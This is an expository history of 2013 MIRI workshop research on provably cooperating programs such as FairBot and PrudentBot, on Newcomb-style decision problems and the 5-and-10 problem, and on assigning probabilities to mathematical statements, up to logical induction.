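Löb's theorem prevented the agents in the tiling paper from trusting successors as strong as themselves. At the same April 2013 workshop, participants also worked on a problem where the theorem helps. It allows two programs by different authors to cooperate in a game that normally rewards betrayal. Each program cooperates because it has proved that the other will.

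### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

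*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the argument for cooperating anyway to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. The argument is that two rational players in the same position must decide alike, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum, so they are choosing between 2 points each and 1 point each. Many decision theorists reject the step from "we are alike" to "we will choose alike".

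A stronger assumption makes the question precise. Suppose that each player is a program and can read the other's source code before it moves. The economist Ken Binmore considered this set-up in the 1980s, with players who exchange their Gödel numbers, though he still thought cooperation irrational. Others found a program that cooperates safely. R. Preston McAfee, J. V. Howard and later Moshe Tennenholtz each described a version of it, which the 2014 paper calls CliqueBot:

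**Cooperate if the opponent's code is identical to this program's code. Otherwise defect.**

Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 points each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a *program equilibrium*, since neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

CliqueBot's weakness is that trivial differences make it defect. As Critch points out, it defects against a program that differs from it only by an added comment, and against the same program written in another programming language. A population of such programs would split into cliques that defect against each other. Programmers could add a list of approved opponents, but then people would have to do all the reasoning in advance. Another idea is for each program to run the other and see what it does, but two programs that both do this never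 finish, because each simulation starts another.

### FairBot

LaVictoire had worked on a way around this before April, and the workshop turned his work into the 2014 paper. The paper replaces running the opponent with proving something about it. Write X(Y) for the move that X makes against Y. The paper's simplest agent is FairBot:

**FairBot(X) = C if PA proves that X(FairBot) = C. Otherwise FairBot(X) = D.**

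The definition refers to FairBot itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. If PA is sound, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because that would require PA to have proved something false.

What FairBot does against a copy of itself is much less clear. Each copy searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs will cooperate because it would be better.

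The two cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer active on the institute's decision theory mailing list, had proved this in an unpublished draft. Let P be the sentence "FairBot(FairBot) = C". By FairBot's definition, if PA proves P, then FairBot cooperates, so P is true. This implication is itself provable in PA, so PA ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P, so the proof that both programs search for exists.

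This version assumes that the two players are the same program, but the argument also works without that assumption. Let A be the sentence that a first FairBot cooperates with a second, and B the sentence that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the definitions, PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each separately. So PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Together these give PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
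4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

The two programs can therefore differ in language, style and even logic. One may search for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They still cooperate, because each can use the proof above, which needs only PA.

A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. A player who replaces one of them with another program gets at most 2 points if that program cooperates, and 1 if it defects, because the remaining FairBot finds no proof that the program will cooperate.

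This cooperation depends on how FairBot is written. A program that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects will defect against a copy of itself, although its rule sounds at least as generous. The argument is the same, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". In both cases, Löb's theorem implies that two copies of the program make whichever move it makes on finding a proof.

### PrudentBot

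FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could safely have got 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, and nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. The example is humorous, but it illustrates that many things that can be described as cooperating are not responding to anyone's choice.

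Their improved agent, PrudentBot, applies a second test. PA+Con here means PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The paper calls this theory PA+1, but the PA+1 used for tiling agents is stronger. DefectBot is a program that always defects.

**PrudentBot(X) = C if PA proves that X(PrudentBot) = C and PA+Con proves that X(DefectBot) = D. Otherwise PrudentBot(X) = D.**

The second test checks that the opponent doesn't cooperate with just anyone. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, and its matches go as follows:

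- **Against DefectBot.** PA proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot defects.
- **Against CooperateBot.** The first test succeeds. The second fails, because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot. So PrudentBot defects and gets 3 points.
- **Against FairBot.** FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, and then PA would be inconsistent. PA+Con rules this out, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and the second test succeeds. Now PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. This is the same circle as between two FairBots, so both cooperate.
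- **Against itself.** PA+Con can carry out the argument for the first match, so it proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The second test succeeds, and the circle again leads to cooperation.

The second test must use a stronger theory than the first. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires proving that a certain sentence has no proof in PA. Such a proof would show that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot would defect even against itself.

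The following table gives the points that the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No program in the table does better than PrudentBot against any of these four opponents.

### Why provability logic settles these games

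No algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether one will cooperate with the other. Barasz and colleagues describe a class of agents for which an algorithm can. A *modal agent* chooses its move only by what can be proved about how its opponent treats it and certain simpler modal agents. One can write its rule as a formula in which every statement about the opponent stands inside a box:

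FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

PrudentBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D])

In the second formula, ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA, so the last part means that PA+Con proves that X defects against DefectBot. CliqueBot is not a modal agent. It can treat two programs differently even when PA proves that they always behave alike, and a modal agent never does this.

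When two modal agents meet, each formula refers to the other, so the definitions are circular. A theorem of provability logic, the logic of the symbol □, guarantees that such definitions have exactly one solution, provided that the unknown statements occur only inside boxes. The solution can be found mechanically by working through levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where □S is true at a level if S is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every boxed sentence is true there, as if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. The moves at each level depend only on the levels below it.

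| Move | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |

A boxed sentence can change from true to false as the levels rise, but it can't change back. Since the formulas contain only finitely many boxes, the moves eventually stop changing. The final moves are the ones the agents actually make, assuming that PA and the theories obtained by adding consistency statements to it are sound. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked the results.

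### What no agent can achieve

PrudentBot's second test refers to an outside program, DefectBot. The paper proves that some reference of this kind is necessary, although it looks inelegant. Suppose that a modal agent X considers only what can be proved about its opponent's move against X, and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot cooperates with X, because FairBot will find the first proof. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with X. Since X has the same evidence about both opponents, it must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

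The paper also considers in what sense an agent could be the best possible. No program can do at least as well as every other program against every opponent, because for any program X there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Restricting the game to modal agents doesn't help, because if two modal agents ever behave differently towards some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. The paper's example of a perverse opponent is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against it, while PrudentBot gets only 1.

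A different difficulty arises with the paper's series of cautious FairBots, each of which needs stronger assumptions about consistency than the last before it cooperates. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with members of the series beyond some point, because a finite rule can check only a limited number of steps ahead.

The authors thought PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody is likely to build a TrollBot by accident. That is plausible, but they could not turn it into a theorem. They also said their results do not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Real agents seldom have a perfectly reliable view of each other's code, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. In other games, several outcomes may be acceptable to both players. Programs like FairBot then still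 have to agree on one of them, and the paper gives no rule for doing so. With three or more players, it is also unclear who will form a coalition against whom.

### The September workshop and updateless decision theory

Cooperation by proof also raises a question about rational choice. Critch imagines two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Once one of them has proved that the other will cooperate, nothing it prints can affect the other's move, so it seems that it could print D and get 3 points instead of 2. But a program that did this would not be FairBot, and its opponent, which reasons about the whole program, including this last step, would never have found a proof that it cooperates.

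Decision theorists knew this difficulty from Newcomb's Problem. In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a superintelligence called Omega presents a player with two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted the player would take both. Omega's predictions have always been right. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects. Since the contents are already fixed, it recommends taking both boxes, and its followers get $1,000. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news. Taking only box B is good evidence that the million is there, so its followers do that and get the million.

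Researchers around MIRI wanted a theory that gets such cases right for better reasons. Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT) selects the policy that leads to the best results overall, where a policy is a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. UDT treats the agent as a computation. If Omega predicts by running the same computation, the computation's output determines both the prediction and the act.

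The September workshop covered these questions. Dai, Slepnev, LaVictoire, Christiano and Yudkowsky attended. So did the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, Ilya Shpitser of the University of Southampton, and Gary Drescher, who had written about a form of Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes. They listed problems that seemed precise enough to work on and extended the research on cooperation by proof. MIRI also credits them with "some progress on formalizing updateless decision theory", but there was no paper from which outsiders could judge how much.

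### The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

The workshop's best-known product is a puzzle that Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong that month as *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013). Box A again holds $1,000. Box B holds a visible number, 1033. Omega's bank pays the player $1 million if this number is prime. Omega chooses a prime if it predicts the player will take only box B, and a composite number if it predicts the player will take both. It predicts correctly 99.9 per cent of the time.

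A separate lottery has drawn a number at random. It pays $2 million if the number is composite and nothing if it is prime, whatever the player does with the boxes. Today the lottery's number is also 1033. The player has played thousands of times before without such a match, so the match isn't suspicious. The player has two minutes to decide, and a trolley will run over anyone who tries to factor the number.

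Both standard theories recommend taking both boxes. On the causal view, the number is already prime or composite, so taking both boxes simply adds $1,000. On the evidential view, taking both boxes is evidence that 1033 is composite, so the player can expect $2 million from the lottery and $1,000 from box A. Taking one box is evidence that 1033 is prime, which means $1 million from Omega and nothing from the lottery.

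The third answer is to take only box B. Nate Soares, who attended the December workshop and later worked at MIRI, explains it in *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, a 2021 post. He uses functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT. The player's way of choosing affects Omega's number but not the lottery's, so it can't improve the chance of winning the lottery and can only change on which days the two numbers match.

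To compare the theories, suppose that the lottery draws a composite number half the time, that Omega matches the lottery's number whenever it can, and that Omega never errs.

- **A causal player always takes both boxes.** Omega therefore always shows a composite number. The player gets $1,000 every time and $2 million half the time, an average of $1,001,000.
- **An evidential player takes both boxes only when the numbers match.** If the lottery's number is composite, Omega matches it and the player gets $2,001,000. If it is prime, Omega has to show a different prime, and the player takes one box and gets $1 million. The average is $1,500,500.
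- **A functional player always takes one box.** The player gets $1 million every time and another $2 million half the time, an average of $2 million.

A reader of *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* asked how taking both boxes could be wrong if people who do so when the numbers match nearly always leave with $2 million, while those who take one box leave with only $1 million. The comparison is misleading because the numbers match on different days for the two kinds of player. Someone who always takes one box sees matching numbers only when the lottery has already drawn a prime, which pays nothing. When the lottery draws a composite number, that player collects $3 million, but the numbers differ, so the comparison leaves that day out.

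Other readers reasonably objected that the problem is underspecified. The averages depend on how often Omega makes the numbers match, which Yudkowsky does not specify. If Omega never matched a composite number for evidential players, they would never see a match, would always take one box, and would do as well as functional players. Soares acknowledged that the ranking can become a tie in some edge cases. A harder case arises if Omega waits for a day when it can match the lottery's number and offers the game only then. Every game would then involve a match, and players who take both boxes would do better.

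Readers also pointed out that transparent boxes with a small chance of error already distinguish UDT from both standard theories. The new puzzle makes taking both boxes more tempting. In the usual examples, at least one of the standard theories gives the right answer, and some people had been choosing between them case by case. Readers also established that 1033 is prime, though the arithmetic they used may count as factoring.

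### The 5-and-10 problem

Attempts to formalize UDT ran into difficulty with a much simpler choice, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10. The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that runs A and returns the amount received. In Slepnev's logical model of UDT, the agent searches for proofs of sentences such as "if A takes 5, then U = 5" and "if A takes 10, then U = 10", and takes the action with the highest proven amount.

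The problem arises because, in classical logic, "if S, then T" is true whenever S is false. If the agent takes 5, then "if A takes 10, then U = 1" is true, and so is every other statement that begins "if A takes 10". The agent might therefore prove this sentence, conclude that taking 10 would bring only $1, and take 5 for that reason, which makes the sentence true. The proof is valid, but the agent is wrong to treat the sentence as a prediction of what would happen if it took 10.

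Fallenstein had been the first to point out this danger, and Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, constructed an agent that falls into it. The agent receives proofs from a separate searcher and checks that they are valid before using them. The searcher is malicious and looks for a proof of one particular sentence:

S: if A takes 5, then U = 5, and if A takes 10, then U = 1.

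If S is provable, the searcher finds a proof and passes it on, the agent verifies it and takes 5, and the world pays $5. Both halves of S are then true, the second only because the agent did not take 10. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA ⊢ □S → S, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ S. The argument has the same form as the proof that two FairBots cooperate, but here the agent gives up $5 as a result.

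In one of Slepnev's remedies, called playing chicken, the agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. A sound theory can't contain such a proof, since the agent would make its conclusion false. The agent therefore never proves "if A takes 10, then U = 1" by proving that it won't take 10.

Misleading implications can also arise in other ways. The later post *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that chooses between two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is consistent, action 1 would intuitively yield 10. But if PA proved this, it could also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and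 hence that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. So the agent takes action 2. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". Playing chicken doesn't help, because PA can't prove that the agent avoids action 1. That would require proving that PA lacks a certain proof, and therefore that PA is consistent.

In December 2013, Fallenstein asked in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* whether the agents of the tiling paper have the same flaw. In their basic form they don't. Such an agent takes an action only if it has proved that taking the action implies reaching its goal. Since it then takes the action, the goal must follow. The agent never relies on a claim about an action it rejects. The same holds for any agent that accepts any action that provably brings at least a fixed amount.

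Fallenstein showed that the problem also arises under a more modest rule than choosing the best possible action, which realistic agents rarely manage. Under this rule, the agent keeps a fallback plan unless it can prove that another plan is better. If the fallback is to take $10, the agent may prove that taking $5 brings $5 and that taking $10 brings $1, and so abandon the better plan. The note removed a worry about the simplest tiling agents but left a problem for the kind of extension that their designers preferred.

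### Cooperation with bounded proofs

FairBot and PrudentBot search through proofs of every length, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues wrote that versions with a limit on proof length would behave the same way, since logicians knew of bounded forms of Löb's theorem. Critch supplied the details in 2016 with a bounded version of the theorem, prompted by Christiano's belief that one should exist.

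Critch measures a proof by its number of characters. Let □ₙA mean that A has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. His theorem concerns a limit f(k) that grows somewhat faster than the number of digits in k:

**If one can prove that, for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then there is a threshold beyond which p(k) is provable for every k.**

Let FairBot_k be the version of FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters, and let p(k) be the statement that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other. If a proof of p(k) fits within k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The condition therefore holds with f(k) = k, and the two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

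The proof has to fit within the length limit it is about, and it can because one argument of fixed length covers all values of k. Applying that argument to a particular k adds little more than the length of the number written out. A number with a hundred digits takes about a hundred characters to write, while a limit of that size allows vastly more. Proofs about proofs add further length, but Critch argues that an efficient encoding keeps the addition small.

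A second theorem covers programs that cooperate if they find a proof that their opponent will, and that allow longer proofs against opponents with longer code. Any two such programs cooperate with each other when their proof-length limits are high enough, even if their code is different. CliqueBot lacks this robustness, which here holds for programs that a computer could run in principle. In practice, trying every candidate proof is hopelessly slow because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of the work in 2019.

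Researchers have also found a way to make simulation work. A program can cooperate with some small probability, and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. Two such programs don't simulate each other forever, because eventually one of them cooperates without running the other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) concerns how programs based on such different solutions interact. FairBot and the copying program, for instance, cooperate with each other. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates with the copying program, it also proves that the copying program is certain to cooperate, so FairBot does cooperate. Löb's theorem then applies as before.

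*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on agents whose behaviour depends on the policies of others, uses a pair of FairBots to illustrate program equilibrium. Its proof that they cooperate is essentially the one in Slepnev's draft, with an unspecified sound theory in place of PA.

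## July and December 2013: assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

A FairBot with a limit on proof length either finds a proof or doesn't, and it has no way to treat an unproved sentence as likely, as mathematicians often do. For example, a mathematician can estimate the chance that an arbitrary hundred-digit number is prime at about 1 in 230, because about 1 in 230 numbers of that size are prime. Yet the number is either prime or not, and a long enough calculation would show which. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about statements that the axioms settle but the reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. Participants in the July and December workshops looked for a principled way to assign probabilities to such statements.

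### Why the usual laws of probability do not help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer running a known program. Someone who does not know the program's input must observe something to learn the output, but someone who knows the input can work out the output just by thinking. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, covers only learning from observation.

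A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability cannot learn by thinking. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose it is true. Arithmetic then proves φ, and so also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ". By the laws of probability, a sentence is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating a single digit. I. J. Good, who also proposed the intelligence explosion, had recognized this difficulty by 1950.

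One could suspend the law until somebody has proved the implication, but that does not determine what the probabilities should be in the meantime. The coherent functions of November 2012 have the same limitation. Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that they can be uncertain about sentences that PA leaves undecided, but never about a digit of π.

### Demski's prior

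A *prior* is an assignment of probabilities made before any evidence comes in. Demski had presented one for logical sentences at a conference in December 2012. It comes from a random process:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with a chance proportional to 2^−ℓ for a sentence of length ℓ, so that each extra symbol halves the chance.
2. Discard the sentence if it contradicts the sentences accepted so far or already follows from them. Otherwise accept it.
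3. Repeat without end.

The prior probability of φ is the chance that the accepted sentences make φ true. Any sentence that does not contradict itself might be drawn first, so none has probability zero, and shorter sentences are more likely to be drawn. No algorithm can always tell whether a sentence contradicts earlier ones, but a computer can approximate the process by searching longer and longer for contradictions and withdrawing any sentence it finds to contradict earlier ones.

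Demski describes the prior's main weakness in "Progress in Logical Priors", an August 2013 post on the blog *You Think Too Much*. The prior's probability for Goldbach's conjecture does not approach 1, no matter how many even numbers one has written as the sum of two primes. The process always keeps some fixed chance of drawing the sentence "there is a counterexample", because that sentence is short and consistent with any list of successful cases. It is consistent even with all of them together, since the counterexample could be a non-standard number.

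### What the July workshop wanted

At the July workshop, the participants spent about a day on Demski's prior and then looked for ways to improve it. The discussion used a standard classification of arithmetical statements:

- A **Π1 statement** has the form "for all n, R(n)", where a finite calculation can check R for any given n. Goldbach's conjecture is an example. So is "PA is consistent", which means that no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction.
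- A **Π2 statement** has the form "for all n there is an m such that R(n, m)". The twin prime conjecture is an example: for every n there is a prime m larger than n such that m + 2 is also prime.

A single counterexample refutes a false Π1 statement, but a false Π2 statement can be harder to refute because one would have to show that for some n, no suitable m exists.

One natural requirement is that a reasoner become certain of any universal statement once it is certain of all the cases. Such a reasoner would become certain of every true Π1 statement, then of more complicated truths built from those, and so on through the whole of arithmetic, so by Tarski's theorem no program could approximate its beliefs. Marcus Hutter, who works on idealized theories of intelligence, had accepted this limitation for a prior meant only as an ideal, but Demski wanted a prior that a computer could approximate.

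He therefore suggested asking for certainty only about true Π1 statements. An AI with such a prior would eventually recognize that its axioms are consistent, which Gödel's theorem prevents it from proving. It could then adopt stronger axioms, and this looked like a step towards an AI that trusts itself.

A reasoner that is certain of true Π1 statements is also certain of true Σ2 statements, which have the form "there is an x such that for all y, R(x, y)". If such a statement is true, some particular x makes it true. For that x, "for all y, R(x, y)" is a true Π1 statement, so it has probability 1, and so does the Σ2 statement it implies. The reasoner is therefore also certain of some facts about its own probabilities. For example, if its probability for φ tends to 0.8, then "from some day on, this probability stays above 0.7" is a true Σ2 statement, so the reasoner is certain of it. This is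 close to the reflection principle of November 2012.

### The July theorem

During the workshop, Will Sawin of Princeton proved that this modest wish also has a bad consequence:

**If a program can approximate a coherent probability assignment, and the assignment gives probability 1 to every true Π1 statement, then it gives probability 0 to some true Π2 statement.**

A liar sentence shows why. Suppose a program each day computes a probability for every sentence, that these probabilities converge to a coherent assignment P, and that P gives probability 1 to the axioms of PA and to all true Π1 statements.

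1. The negation of a Π2 statement is a Σ2 statement. P is certain of the true Σ2 statements, so it gives every *false* Π2 statement probability 0.
2. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence D equivalent to "for every k there is a day after day k on which D's probability is below 1/k". This is a Π2 statement, because the program computes each day's probability. Since the probabilities converge, D is true exactly if P(D) = 0.
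3. If D were false, step 1 would give P(D) = 0, and then D would be true. So D is true, and therefore P(D) = 0.

Sawin and Demski wrote a report on the theorem that month, but MIRI did not publish it until December 2014. In the abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2014), they word the conclusion a little differently, writing that some short true Π2 statements get "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities". A reader later asked whether a 1982 theorem by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir had already covered the result. It probably had not, because Gaifman and Snir's probabilities cannot be defined in arithmetic, whereas Sawin's theorem concerns probabilities that a program can approximate.

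Demski considered the error rather severe. Probabilities in mathematics are meant to let a reasoner give an unproved truth a middling value instead of rejecting it outright, and a reasoner that updates by Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. He was willing to tolerate some of these errors, since the November construction also gives probability 1 to a false liar sentence. But the theorem does not limit the errors to liar sentences, and he thought there might be many more.

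Herreshoff suggested avoiding this problem by drawing only Π1 statements in the random process. The true ones can then become certain, but the process may never settle a more complicated statement X, so the probabilities of X and not-X can add up to less than 1. One can defend this by treating probabilities as betting odds, because a bet on a statement that nobody ever settles never pays out. Demski found the general idea promising but this version perhaps too limiting.

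### Hahn's example from December

In July the difficulty was moving from particular cases to a general law. In December the participants studied the opposite step, from a statistical law to a single case. Hahn describes this work, which he did with Christiano and others, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*.

Hahn imagines a mathematician who considers only a finite set S of sentences. The laws of probability need to hold only within S, and two sentences must have the same probability only if they can be proved equivalent using sentences in S alone. This mathematician can be certain of PA's axioms and still be unsure of a theorem whose proof needs sentences outside S.

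The group wanted a prior that a computer can calculate and update quickly, that converges as S grows, and that never gives a sentence a negligible probability without a logical reason. They also wanted it to handle statistics sensibly, so that on learning that 90 per cent of a series of statements are true, with nothing else to distinguish them, it would give each a probability of about 0.9. Christiano had noticed that Demski's prior does not seem to do this.

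Let Q(1), Q(2) and so on be statements with no logical connection to one another. By symmetry, Demski's process accepts Q(n) or its negation with equal chance, so each has probability 1/2. Now suppose one learns that exactly 90 per cent of the statements from Q(1) to Q(10^100) are true, so that 10^99 of them are false. According to Hahn, the process then runs as follows:

- It in effect tosses a fair coin for each of the first 2 × 10^99 statements that it draws. About half of these, 10^99, come out false.
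- That uses up all the false statements allowed, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 must be true.

If the process drew the statements in a uniformly random order, each would have the correct probability, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9. But it tends to draw short sentences first, so a statement such as Q(7) almost always falls in the coin-tossing stage and keeps a probability of about 0.5. The same is true of Q(c), where c is the last hundred digits of the whole-number part of π times 7^7^7^7, because this description of c is short although the number itself looks random. Under the prior, the expected share of exceptions among easily described cases is therefore about half, although only a tenth of all cases are exceptions.

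Hahn thought the most promising repair was to change the statistical statement from "90 per cent of the cases are true" to "a case drawn at random, with short ones more likely, is true with probability 0.9". Short cases then count for most of the average, so the process can no longer make half of them false. But the language has no expression for the weights that favour short sentences. Hahn thought that one could add new symbols for them and extend the rules of coherence accordingly. Another idea, from Christiano, was to choose the coherent assignment that maximizes a quantity resembling entropy, a measure of how noncommittal a set of probabilities is.

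### Whether the example works

In the comments on *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, the reader who objected to Hahn's calculation illustrated the mistake with three statements, a, b and c. Tossing a coin for each gives eight equally likely combinations. Learning that exactly one statement is true rules out five of them. The remaining three are equally likely, so each statement has probability 1/3. Hahn's method instead includes this information from the start and tosses a coin for a, which gives that statement probability 1/2. In the large example, proper updating gives every statement a probability of exactly 0.9.

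In his modified example, Hahn let the process draw the statistical statement too. Let q be "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and suppose the process draws a first, then q, then b and c. Both a and q are true in a quarter of runs, and a is false and q is true in another quarter. Among the runs where q is true, a is true half the time, and b and c are each true a quarter of the time. Conditioning on q in this way is proper updating, but it still favours the statement drawn first.

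The reply largely works for the large example. Fair coin flips would almost never make exactly 90 per cent of 10^100 statements true, but the process has a reasonable chance of drawing a short sentence that asserts this. So in nearly all the runs where the sentence is true, the process accepted it, or something that implies it, near the beginning. The objection is correct only for a process that cannot draw such sentences.

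Another reader thought that Hahn had considered too few of these runs, since the process might also draw a simple law, such as "Q(n) is true exactly if n is not divisible by 10", which makes 90 per cent of the statements true. Hahn replied that the truths might be too irregular for any simple law. The reader answered that the process could then draw a looser theory. A theory in which Q(n) is true whenever at least one of two random-looking properties holds gives it a probability of 0.75, and variations come closer to 0.9. But the reader conceded that the probabilities of easily described cases might stay closer to 0.5. The defect is therefore probably real, though smaller than Hahn's figure suggests.

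### From random sentences to a market

Over the next few years, researchers kept changing Demski's process. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a version by Fallenstein, Demski and a colleague that draws random programs instead of sentences. A program can print infinitely many sentences, so one draw can add a whole set of axioms. In *Inductive Coherence* (April 2016), Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues considered what happens before the limit. Coherence alone doesn't constrain calculations that are still running, so they added conditions on the finite approximations as well.

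*Logical Induction* followed in September and replaced the list of wanted properties with a single test based on a stock market. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on day n is the price of its share that day, and the reasoner must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process produces theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have produced every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

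The traders are strategies that a program can compute in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time allowed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems produced so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount under any of these assignments but can rise without limit. The reasoner is a **logical inductor** if no such trader exploits its prices.

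Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum before the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day afterward, so these prices fail the test.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the theorem "φ or ψ" appears, at least one of the two sentences is true under every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only when someone proved a sentence, their prices would measure provability, and shares of every unprovable sentence would be worthless.

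The test relaxes the standard used in a classical argument for the laws of probability, that a rational person's beliefs should never guarantee a bookmaker a profit. That standard is too strict here because a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π is certain to win against anyone who has not. Garrabrant and colleagues protect the reasoner only against betting strategies that are quick to compute.

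They also proved that an algorithm can pass the test. It combines all the permitted traders into one, adding more of them each day, and then looks for prices at which this combined trader would not trade. Such prices exist because the traders must act *continuously*, meaning that a small change in price makes only a small change in what they buy. If a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, it does neither at some price in between. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many sentences at once, as in the proof of November 2012, but this time a program can find the prices.

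### What a logical inductor learns

Many other properties follow from the test, and the proof usually describes a trader who would profit if the property failed. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price converges. In the limit, the prices are coherent and every theorem has probability 1.

Demski's prior also has a coherent limit, so the advance is in what happens before the limit. A slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and is a theorem, but proving it may require running the program for an enormous time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in every such case the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. They compare this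 to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

When sentences have no predictable pattern, the inductor learns how often they are true. If no permitted trader can predict certain distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. This is close to what Hahn's group wanted, but the result concerns long series of statements that the reasoner can eventually check. It does not establish the right probability for a reasoner to assign to one particular case after learning a statistical law.

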